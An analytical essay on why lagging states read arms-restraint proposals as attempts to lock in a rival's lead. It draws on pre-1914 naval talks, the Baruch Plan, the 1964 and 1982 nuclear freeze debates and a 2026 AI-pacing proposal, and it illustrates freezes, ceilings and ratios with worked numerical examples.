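# Why rival states read restraint proposals as bids to lock in advantage

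## What a restraint proposal is and what rivals suspect

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow the pace at which they improve their most capable models. He also wanted the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China so that the United States would maintain its edge. Two days later, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry used the word "fearmongering" when asked about the essay, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

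A restraint proposal is an offer by a state, or by people whom others take to speak for it, that rivals jointly stop, limit or slow a military or strategic technology. Amodei's essay is a recent case. Earlier ones include the naval limits of the 1920s, the Baruch Plan (the US plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy) and the nuclear test bans of the Cold War. When the offer is made, one state, the leader, is usually ahead in the technology, and the other is the laggard. The laggard usually suspects lock-in, meaning that the agreement will preserve a lead that would otherwise have shrunk or vanished. A halt keeps a laggard that was catching up from gaining ground, but it protects one that was falling further behind.

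### The main forms of restraint

A freeze holds each side at its present level, so it preserves any gap between them. In 1964 the United States offered the Soviet Union a partial freeze on the number and characteristics of offensive and defensive strategic nuclear vehicles. Moscow refused, arguing that the freeze would keep it strategically inferior, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*.

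An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for every state. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the main case in Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence bases each, and later one. A ceiling is easier for a state that is behind to accept than a freeze, because it can still build up to the limit, though the leader may reach the limit first and with more experience of the technology.

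A treaty that sets a fixed ratio states the inequality in its text. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States held a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage. In return, the Americans agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which Maurer judges gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia.

A ban forbids a capability outright. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did this for American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some bans exempt states that already had the weapon by a cut-off date, so the choice of date determines which states may keep it.

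A moratorium halts an activity such as testing, usually for a limited time and sometimes on one side alone. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same, and a joint halt followed seven months later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a form of restraint he calls pacing, which would limit the rate of progress without halting the training of models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. If both sides improve at the same reduced speed, the leader stays ahead.

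### Why a willing rival may still refuse

A state can want restraint and still turn it down, because it cannot be sure how the other side will use the result. This reflects the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*: many of the ways a state tries to make itself more secure make other states less secure. His example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When the British statesman Ramsay MacDonald explained his country's naval disarmament policy to the Japanese between the world wars, he said that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis remarks that the problem was the consequences of British policy, whatever the British wanted.

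A rival that receives a restraint proposal has to guess which of two games the proposer is playing, because the proposal would sound the same in either. In the Stag Hunt, both players like joint restraint best, and each abandons it only for fear that the other will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by arming while the other holds back. In Jervis's account of the Stag Hunt, a player who voices suspicion makes betrayal more likely all round, because the others then expect that player to betray them.

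The guess matters more when being wrong would do more harm. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the US had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who expect catastrophe if a rival gets a technology first will scrutinize any request to stop developing it.

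They will also look at relative gains, meaning what their state gets from an agreement compared with what its rival gets. A halt may spare both sides expense and danger and still leave one of them in a stronger position. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares three outcomes: Britain builds a line and gains a defensive advantage; Russia builds one and gains an offensive advantage; or both build, and each spends a good deal of money to end up where it started. On that reasoning, Britain should build. The memorandum never mentions a fourth outcome, in which neither side builds and both keep their money.

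Cold War governments reasoned similarly. Maurer finds that US leaders privately judged arms control proposals by the relative advantages they gave each superpower. So when a rival asks which side a proposal would favor, the proposer has probably already asked the same question.

One way to calm such fears is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Statements seldom qualify, but Amodei's first step comes closer. Without waiting for competitors, Anthropic committed itself to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing, employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. A company that meant to break its promises would not want them there. The signal is still weak for Beijing, because Anthropic gives up some privacy but the United States gives up no advantage over China, and because the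 commitment came in the same essay as the request for chip controls.

The other remedy is verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply. A state that can detect cheating in time needs less trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model how a state that has agreed not to arm decides whether to cheat. The state compares the gain from arming in secret, minus the cost, with the loss it would suffer if the deal collapsed, weighted by the chance of being caught. Better monitoring raises that chance, but it may also reveal information that helps an enemy in war. When it reveals too much, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

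Their evidence from the years between the world wars shows the difference this makes. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them, so the great powers could limit them without inspectors. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made civil aeroplanes could soon switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have monitored it. Britain opposed inspection partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material had run, but outsiders can mistake that kind of secrecy for an attempt to hide weapons.

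Breakout is a rapid return to the forbidden activity by a party that leaves or cheats. The test halt of 1958 ended that way after nearly three years, when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. The danger is rarely equal on both sides, because a state that keeps its laboratories and test ranges busy can resume faster than one that lets them decline. The ABM Treaty permitted testing at specified ranges and research, but not testing, on more exotic systems. It also let a party withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a provision that the Washington officials who most wanted an American advantage had insisted on.

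### Effect, intent and knowability

Arguments about lock-in tend to conflate three questions, even though answering one does not settle the others: whether the proposal would preserve a lead, whether the proposer wanted it to, and whether the rival could have known, given what it could see at the time.

The first question is about effect. To answer it, the analyst has to forecast how the gap would have changed with no agreement and compare that with the gap under the proposed terms. Motives are not part of this comparison. MacDonald may have been sincere about Japan, but a Japanese admiral could still have counted the ships and objected to the result.

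A rival's complaint about a proposal's effect also doesn't prove that the effect caused the proposal to fail. Moscow said that the freeze of 1964 would keep it in an inferior position. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to monitoring instead. They argue that the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969–72 succeeded because satellites could by then watch missile deployments from outside. Washington certainly had not worked out how to check a freeze. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting on a paper of 6 June 1964 lists four unresolved issues, including the controls on launchers, the limits on research and prototype testing, and the need for aerial surveillance. But the Soviet missile force also grew enormously between 1964 and 1972, so the later success fits the Soviet explanation about as well as Coe and Vaynman's.

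Intent is harder to establish, partly because a government may have more than one. Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control. Disarmament aims for fewer weapons and weaker military lobbies, stability aims to limit the weapons that reward striking first, and advantage aims to keep the military balance in favour of states considered peaceful. The Nixon administration pursued both stability and advantage. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to stop missile defences because they thought them destabilising. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought the United States was ahead in missile defence and wanted room to exploit that lead. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, combined the two views in a May 1969 memorandum to Nixon, hoping for an agreement that would preserve "'equality'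 at worst and a U.S. edge at best." There are therefore documents to support either reading of what the United States wanted from the treaty.

Soviet negotiators could not read that memorandum, which raises the third question, whether a rival can know the proposer's motives. They could read the draft terms, watch which weapons the Americans went on building, and follow the quarrels in Congress. From such evidence, a careful official might form a reasonable suspicion that later turns out to be false, or trust a proposer who did not deserve it. Even an official who knew the proposer's intentions perfectly could not be sure of later policy because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors. Occasionally a proposer removes part of the doubt by writing publicly, as Amodei did when he wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage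 or the United States' lead in AI." A Chinese official can tell from this sentence that Amodei expects the lead to survive, but not whether he proposed pacing in order to protect it.

Each question needs different evidence, and later sections treat them separately. Weapon counts and production rates help show what effect a proposal would have. Internal papers help show what the proposer intended, though historians have far more of them from Washington than from Moscow. Evidence about what the rival could have known comes from what it could observe at the time and from experiments on whether people devalue an offer merely because an adversary made it.

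### Suspicion in both directions

Washington has made the same complaint that Moscow made in 1964. In March 1982 President Reagan rejected an immediate nuclear freeze, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would preserve. He wanted both sides to cut to equal levels first and then freeze. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called in May for a freeze as soon as talks began, Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, replied that it might tempt Moscow into nuclear blackmail or even a first strike. Yet the freeze resolution then before Congress rested on the premise that the two arsenals were roughly equal. Americans disagreed about whether either side was ahead, and therefore about what a freeze would lock in.

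A leader can read a laggard's offer as a bid for time to catch up. The fear has some basis, because governments have used limits to gain time. Laird had asked for a missile-defence system with a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for the first phase only when the vice president broke a 50–50 tie, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest. They then came to support a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviet Union to the few sites that Congress would allow the United States. Maurer concludes that those who sought advantage saw the finished treaty as a temporary measure that would hold off Soviet deployments while American technology improved and the politics at home changed. The United States was ahead in the technology but behind in its ability to deploy it, and a state in that position gains a great deal from a pause by the other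 side.

American sceptics of arms control also worry about what happens after an agreement is signed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that opponents with hostile designs will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. It also contends that Washington is typically reluctant to call out violations and keeps to an agreement long after the other side has stopped. If that is right, a state that is behind can gain on the leader by signing an agreement and not slowing down, because the leader does slow down and its government is reluctant to call out the violation.

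## Who gains when two unequal powers stop

A halt can help a laggard, but it hurts one that would otherwise have overtaken the leader. Suppose the leader's arsenal stands at 100 and grows by 10 a year, while the laggard's stands at 60 and grows by 20. With no agreement, the laggard draws level in year 4, when both have 140, and leads by 160 to 150 in year 5. Under a freeze signed today, the laggard still trails by 40 in year 5 instead of leading by 10, which leaves it 50 points worse off relative to its rival.

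Now suppose the laggard adds only 5 a year. Without an agreement it would trail by 150 to 85 in year 5, a gap of 65. The same freeze would make that gap 25 points smaller. Two officials could agree about every weapon in service today and still disagree about which side the freeze helps if they expect the laggard to grow at different rates.

### How other limits change the result

The table shows where the two sides would stand in year 5 under different terms, with the leader's figure first.

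| Terms | Laggard adds 20 a year | Laggard adds 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 150–160 (laggard ahead by 10) | 150–85 (leader ahead by 65) |
| Freeze today | 100–60 (leader ahead by 40) | 100–60 (leader ahead by 40) |
| Fixed ratio of 10 to 6 | 150–90 (leader ahead by 60) | 150–85 (leader ahead by 65) |
| Equal ceiling at 160 | 150–160 (laggard ahead by 10) | 150–85 (leader ahead by 65) |
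| Growth limit of 10 a year | 150–110 (leader ahead by 40) | 150–85 (leader ahead by 65) |
| Growth limit of 5 a year | 125–85 (leader ahead by 40) | 125–85 (leader ahead by 40) |

A fixed ratio is the worst of these terms for the fast laggard if the gap between the arsenals is what matters. When the leader builds from 100 to 150, the laggard must stop at 90, and the gap widens from 40 to 60. The gap shrinks if both sides cut. If each halves its original arsenal, they end at 50 and 30, with a gap of 20.

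The equal ceiling is the only limit in the table that lets the fast laggard catch up. The fast laggard reaches the ceiling of 160 in year 5, the leader reaches it in year 6, and they stay level. The leader also gains, because without the ceiling it would trail 180 to 160 in year 6. The slow laggard gains little for a long time. It has only 90 when the leader stops in year 6, and it doesn't reach 160 until year 20. A lower ceiling of 100 would help it sooner, because the leader would have to stop today and the slow laggard would draw level in year 8.

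A yearly growth limit of 10 applies equally to both powers but does not slow this leader, which was already growing by 10. The fast laggard has to halve its pace, so the gap stays at 40, although the laggard rises from 60 to 73 per cent of the leader's strength. A percentage limit is even harsher on the laggard, because 10 per cent allows the leader 10 points in the first year and the laggard only 6.

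The length of the agreement also matters. If a freeze lapses after five years and both sides resume at their old rates, the fast laggard catches up in year 9 instead of year 4. If the freeze is permanent, the laggard never catches up.

### What a freeze leaves in place

Large weapons take years to build, but the example assumes that both sides stop on the same day. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* records Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, telling Parliament in 1912 that its decisions that year would mainly settle the navy's strength two years later. If both sides in the example stop ordering weapons but finish two years' worth of earlier orders, they end at 120 and 100, which halves the gap. A laggard that is building faster than the leader will therefore prefer a ban on new orders to a ban on deliveries, and the leader will prefer the opposite.

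A freeze also cannot take away what engineers already know. Hansard records another speaker in the 1912 naval debates saying that Britain owed part of its lead in dreadnoughts, the new all-big-gun battleships, to having started on them considerably earlier than any other power. British shipyards would have kept that experience if building had stopped.

Skilled workers are easier to lose. If the fast laggard's workforce scatters during a five-year freeze and the laggard can resume at only 10 a year, it never catches up. If the leader loses its people instead and resumes at 5 while the laggard resumes at 20, the laggard catches up in less than three years.

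Existing weapons remain too, even when a treaty puts some of them out of use. *Limitation of Armaments*, by the German lawyer Wehberg, reprints a 1902 naval agreement between Argentina and Chile. The two countries gave up the warships they were building and promised not to enlarge their fleets for five years without eighteen months' notice. To balance the fleets, Chile disarmed one battleship and Argentina two. The crews took the coal, ammunition and smaller guns ashore, but the ships stayed afloat with enough men aboard to maintain them, and either government could rearm them after giving notice. A French critic, Picard, dismissed the terms as promises that would not have survived necessity, but Wehberg replied that both sides had kept them.

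Industry also gives both sides a reason to refuse. When Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building in 1913, some Germans objected that it would cause a shipbuilding crisis in both countries, the Taranaki Daily News (1913) reported. A pause would do less harm to a state whose shipyards had other customers.

### Bargaining over the terms

Both sides in the example might prefer any of these limits to an expensive race and still fail to agree on one, because the fast laggard wants the ceiling and the leader wants the ratio. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that neither side can improve for itself without making the other worse off. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* applied this idea to broadcasting, radio frequencies and satellites. He found that states disagreed mainly about which point on the frontier to choose, and that their interests and relative power explained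 the outcomes.

In arms control a state also has to consider what its rival will do with a larger share. Joseph Grieco's article "Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation" made this relative-gains problem central to a long debate about why states turn down deals that would benefit them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the problem blocks a deal only if the state that gains more cannot promise not to use the gain to extract further concessions, and the two states cannot divide the benefits in a way that leaves their bargaining power unchanged. Duncan Snidal had pointed out that Grieco's side never explained why states could not divide the benefits better. Grieco answered that states do sometimes receive unequal gains and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely solve the problem through bargaining.

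The promise is hard to make credible because retaliation may stop working. A state can normally answer cheating by cheating in return, but if the first deal has weakened it, its threat to do so is less of a deterrent. Robert Powell and Fearon modelled several such situations.

A freeze complicates Fearon's second condition. It keeps the balance of power from shifting, but a laggard that is catching up quickly still objects because it expected to improve on today's balance. An equal ceiling creates the opposite problem for the leader, because the laggard cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength against the leader once it has caught up. The political scientist Tingley finds that the more a side values the future, the more reason it has to refuse an efficient deal when it expects to lose bargaining strength.

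Fearon separates all this from a simpler obstacle, haggling. In his model, two states can choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each holds out for the one it likes better, and both lose out while they have no agreement. Once one gives in, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a state can cheat for a while before the other notices. A deal is easier to enforce when cheating is detected faster and when the states care more about the future. If neither state expects any deal to hold, neither has a reason to bargain seriously.

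Caring about the future also makes each state hold out longer. Let x and y be the first state's share of the benefits under the deal it prefers and the deal it likes less. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses per year without a deal, and r the rate at which both discount the future. Winning the argument is then worth (x − y)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. If neither side gives in at once, the average wait for an agreement is:

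(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Suppose the two deals would give the first state 60 or 40 per cent of the benefits, and that each state loses 0.5 a year by waiting. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the states wait a little over a year on average. At 2 per cent, they wait about five and a half years. So a treaty meant to last for decades is harder to conclude than a short one, because the state that gives in must live with worse terms for longer.

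Fearon admits that his evidence is rough, since nobody can directly measure how much a government values the future. He contrasts border settlements, which states expect to last and often dispute for decades, with joint interventions in currency markets, which they arrange quickly. He also applies the model to the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." Fearon takes this as a decision to hold out for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, a historian of the same talks, concludes that most US officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could imagine getting, which would mean they were not holding out for a better deal.

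The model fits the strategic arms talks of 1969–72 better. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making those talks possible, and Fearon agrees that serious bargaining could not have begun without them. But he finds that once the satellites were in place, the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and what levels each side could keep relative to the other.

### British naval proposals before 1914

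In 1907 Britain had ten dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had five. According to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Germany's navy laws were designed to give it two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, reasoned that such a fleet would have a fighting chance in the North Sea and would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. A freeze in 1907 would have held Germany at one ship for every two British ones.

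British reformers were preparing terms for the second Hague Peace Conference, which met in the summer of 1907. In 1906, a London committee of peers, lawyers and others had suggested that the powers cut naval spending in proportion for five years or, failing that, stop its growth for three. The first option would have kept the ratio of spending the same. The second would have limited how much both fleets grew each year without stopping their growth.

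The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, then published an article in favour of limiting armaments. He assumed that Britain would stay supreme at sea, and said that the rest of the world regarded its navy as non-aggressive. The Spectator (1907) reported on 20 April that Ernst Bassermann, leader of the National Liberals in the German parliament, had replied that Britain was forcing Germany either to look like the disturber of the peace or to accept an arrangement to its own disadvantage. On 30 April Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow announced that Germany would not take part in discussing arms limits at The Hague.

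Campbell-Bannerman called the suspicion that he wanted to embarrass Germany "absolutely unfounded," according to the New Zealand Herald's *Britain and Germany* (1907). The Spectator, a sympathetic British weekly, believed that the prime minister was sincere, but on 4 May it conceded that his offer would preserve Britain's advantage, calling it a proposal to "stereotype the existing state of affairs." Britain would spend less and stay in control of the sea, and the other powers would guarantee its security there. The magazine thought that only an offer to give up naval supremacy would have impressed the Germans, and it considered such an offer unthinkable.

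At the conference in August, Britain made a much smaller offer, to exchange building plans each year with any power willing to do the same. The delegates unanimously passed a resolution urging governments to study the question. In February 1908 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Parliament there was no point in one power sending out its plans until others were ready to exchange theirs (Hansard, 1908).

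Churchill made a more specific offer. John H. Maurer (2014), a naval historian who is not the Maurer of the ABM Treaty study, traces three versions of his "naval holiday." In March 1912 Churchill said that if Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. He also warned that Britain would build two ships for every one Germany added to its programme. In March 1913 he offered to drop four British ships for two German ones. He repeated those numbers in October, adding that Britain would save £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

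The offer was reasonable on the numbers. Churchill told Parliament that a joint pause could not harm Germany's relative position, and dropping two British ships for each German one would have improved it slightly. The two navies also wanted similar ratios. Churchill's standard was sixteen British ships to ten German, and Tirpitz's original goal works out at fifteen to ten. The Spectator reported Churchill's remark that the two governments were in practical agreement on the proportion for the next three or four years, though they had made no bargain.

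German leaders still refused. In April 1913 Bethmann Hollweg, Bülow's successor, publicly called such a proposal a great step forward and said Germany would wait for concrete terms, according to the Press Association's *Britain and Germany*. Maurer calls a similar statement disingenuous, because German leaders were working behind the scenes to prevent any deal. Britain's ambassador in Berlin reported that the Germans kept suspecting Churchill had "something up his sleeve." They wanted a political understanding with Britain before any limit on ships. Tirpitz also worried about his own parliament, where the Social Democrats, who opposed a bigger navy, had become the largest party in 1912. He feared that if a pause became popular there, he might never be able to restart his building programme.

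British motives were also mixed. Churchill needed the votes of Liberals who disliked naval spending, and a German refusal would help him justify more ships. He had also written that nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that its efforts left it "more hopelessly behind-hand." Maurer nonetheless thinks he sincerely wanted to end the race. Bönker considers the talk of holidays after 1912 strictly propaganda. In his account, Britain had earlier wanted a deal to keep a clear superiority at the lowest possible cost, though a government can sincerely want a deal for that reason.

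The German forecast held up poorly. When war came in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany had risen from 50 to 58 per cent of the British total since 1907, but the gap had grown from five ships to nineteen. A freeze in 1907 would have frustrated a German planner who cared about the ratio and, in hindsight, helped one who cared about how many more ships Britain had. Bönker adds that German naval leaders struggled until 1914 to admit that they had lost the race. They went on judging offers as if Germany were building fast enough to catch up, after it no longer was.

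### The American debate on a nuclear freeze

President Reagan claimed that a freeze would preserve Soviet superiority, and his claim was strongest for land-based intercontinental missiles. George Shultz, who became secretary of state in 1982, later described them as an area of "very strong Soviet comparative advantage," as quoted by the historian Lawrence Wittner in Boston Review. The administration planned to respond with 200 new MX missiles, which a freeze would have stopped.

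Supporters of the freeze compared whole arsenals. The United States kept a larger share of its warheads on submarines and bombers, so a Soviet lead in land-based missiles did not prove a Soviet lead overall.

The administration had political reasons to press its case. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, recalled that officials saw the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, the movement behind the proposal, as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. From the spring of 1982 until late spring 1983, he ran a group that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. Each official had to make at least four appearances in thirty days. In November 1982 Reagan charged that Soviet agents had instigated the movement. This history is a reason to check the claim about land-based missiles separately from the administration's campaign against the freeze,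 though it doesn't make the claim false.

Congress then funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles, and the United States began to look more likely to stay behind than to catch up. In the worked example, a laggard that expects to stay behind gains from a halt. US officials did become keener on an agreement. Shultz said that the difficulty of deploying land-based missiles had always been a reason to push hard in the strategic arms talks. But the officials wanted reductions rather than a freeze, because a deep enough cut would shrink the Soviet advantage, while a freeze would only stop it from growing.

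The administration had already proposed an equal ceiling of zero for the shorter-range missiles in Europe, but only Moscow had to give up weapons it already had. Under this "zero option" of November 1981, the Soviet Union would remove 1,100 missiles and the United States would not deploy missiles it had yet to build. One senior arms control official said the aim was to make the talks fail so that the American missiles could be deployed, while others denied it. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was reluctant to make the offer because he feared the Soviets would accept.

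### How both sides can believe they are behind

In year 3 of the fast-laggard example, the leader has 130 and the laggard 120. The laggard can truthfully complain that it is behind, and the leader that it will be behind in two years. A freeze in year 3 would preserve the leader's advantage of 10, but a freeze in year 5 would preserve an equal advantage for the laggard. British politicians before 1914 worried similarly about a lead they still held. The speaker who gave the 1907 figure of ten dreadnoughts to five added that the ratio was "decreasing every year."

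Two states with equal totals can also each think they are behind, because they focus on different weapons. Suppose one has 100 missiles on land and 60 on submarines, while the other has 60 on land and 100 on submarines. If each most fears the type in which its rival leads, each sees a deficit of 40, and a freeze on both types would make both deficits permanent.

Rival states may also need their forces for different jobs. Britain planned its navy to protect an empire against every possible enemy, so a British admiral could not assume that all his ships would be in the North Sea when the German fleet came out. Churchill also feared a surprise attack while British ships were scattered among their home bases. But a German admiral looking at the same totals saw a navy almost twice the size of his own.

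Secrecy makes each side's estimate worse. During the naval scare of 1909, the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up construction of capital ships, while Germans feared that Britain was about to attack. In May 1914 Churchill drew up an agenda for a possible meeting with Tirpitz at Kiel. Besides the naval holiday, it included mutual inspections, which he hoped would reduce the spying that kept both countries suspicious. Grey and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, refused to let him go.

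## Which side must act first: the Baruch Plan and inspection

In 1946 Washington and Moscow both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, which meant an equal limit of zero. Only the United States had any to destroy, so the two governments argued about whether it should do so before or after an international system of control was working.

The order mattered because each side feared what the other might do between the first step and the second. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviet Union, which already had the larger army, could build a bomb in secret. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States was still armed.

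### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, asked his deputy Dean Acheson to chair a committee on atomic policy. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power and development agency.

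In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by the consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority. This international body would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.

The consultants doubted that inspection alone would work. If governments ran their own plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. Inspectors would have much less to do if only the Authority could run such plants, because any national plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Governments could still operate research reactors and some power stations with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be hard to turn into a bomb.

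The plan was mainly a warning system. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but the consultants estimated that it would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to go to war. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could gain much by seizing the ones it could reach.

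The consultants' first draft hardly discussed how to get from an American monopoly to this arrangement. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how Acheson's committee pressed them to add a section on stages. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the monopoly in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted stages explicit enough to show where Americans would stand if another country "doublecrossed them." The consultants thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, but they gave in because someone else would have written the section otherwise.

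Acheson's committee then described four stages at which the United States would share what it knew:

1. During the talks, it would reveal enough theory for other governments to judge the plan.
2. When the Authority came into existence, it would share most of the remaining science.
3. When the Authority was ready to run plants, it would share the industrial know-how.
4. When the Authority took over research on explosives, it would share the design of the bomb.

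The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. Control of physical assets would follow a similar order, starting with mines, then plants, then explosives. The United States could keep making bombs after it proposed the plan, and even after the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some later stage, and the committee left the date to the US government.

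*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan broke down partway through, the United States would still be ahead in atomic weapons. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read that its drafters expected the United States to stay ahead until the last stages.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept most of the consultants' design, but he added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a decision to use force.

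In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued on technical grounds that there would be too little time for debate if a state seized one of the Authority's plants, because it might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions as unworkable. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable.

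Removing the veto mattered a great deal to Moscow because most UN members were closer to Washington. Without it, a pro-American majority could lawfully authorize a war against the Soviet Union for breaking the atomic rules. Washington had itself insisted on the veto when it helped write the UN Charter in 1945, because it did not want anyone to order American forces into action without its consent. In 1948 a Senate committee again defended the veto over the use of armed force.

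Baruch made his one concession to mining executives rather than to Moscow. They had lobbied him against international ownership of uranium deposits, and he replaced it with a vaguer "dominion" whose form would vary from place to place.

Baruch was no more specific than the consultants about when the United States would give up its bombs. It would stop making them, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge once an adequate system of control was in "effective operation" and punishments were in place. He gave no dates, and the American memoranda that followed added none.

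### Gromyko reverses the order

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention that would ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons. Parties would have three months to destroy their stocks. Governments would consider how to ensure compliance only after the ban took effect, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

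The table compares what each side would have held at each step. The entries for the American plan are approximate because the plan left much of its schedule to negotiation.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **American plan:** talks | Bombs, plants and know-how; it can go on making bombs | Larger army and a secret bomb programme; it learns some theory |
| Authority takes control of uranium | Bombs and plants; it may still be making bombs | Larger army; foreign surveyors on its soil and no uranium of its own for a bomb |
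| Authority takes over plants | Existing bombs, until a date not yet fixed | Larger army; no bombs |
| Controls fully working | No bombs, but experience of building them | Larger army; no bombs and no experience of building them |
| **Soviet plan:** ban takes effect | No bombs, but plants and know-how | Larger army and a bomb programme that nobody inspects |
| Later agreement on controls, if any | No bombs | Larger army; no bombs |

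Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would lose control of its uranium before the United States had to give up any bombs. For the country that is behind, this stage is worse than a freeze, because the leader could keep building. The Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could search for Soviet ones. The Soviet government admitted that nothing guaranteed that a second agreement, on controls, would follow the first.

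Neither side would act first. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm against it. In October Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices by disarming.

The disagreement over order extended to the meaning of "destruction." The Commission's majority wanted to dismantle the bombs and put their nuclear fuel to peaceful use. A Soviet amendment called for the destruction of the weapons and did not mention the fuel. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger, because a government could make it into new bombs. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons, and the delegates never agreed on a definition.

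In February 1947 Gromyko defended banning atomic weapons before controls were settled. He told the Security Council that governments had already banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, so they could ban atomic weapons too. The records of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) show that he also thought work on controls could continue after a ban. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas, not its possession, so a country that kept its own gas could still retaliate against a violator. If the United States had destroyed its bombs, it could not have retaliated with atomic weapons, at least until it built more.

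### How Moscow read the plan

On 29 October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a way to keep the American atomic monopoly. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, he called the plan egotistical and argued that nobody could lock a scientific question in a drawer. He warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

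In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines Molotov's exchanges with Stalin that autumn. Two days before the speech, Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* asked Stalin (code name "Druzhkov") to approve a four-point resolution that made a ban on atomic weapons the first task of disarmament but left out inspection.

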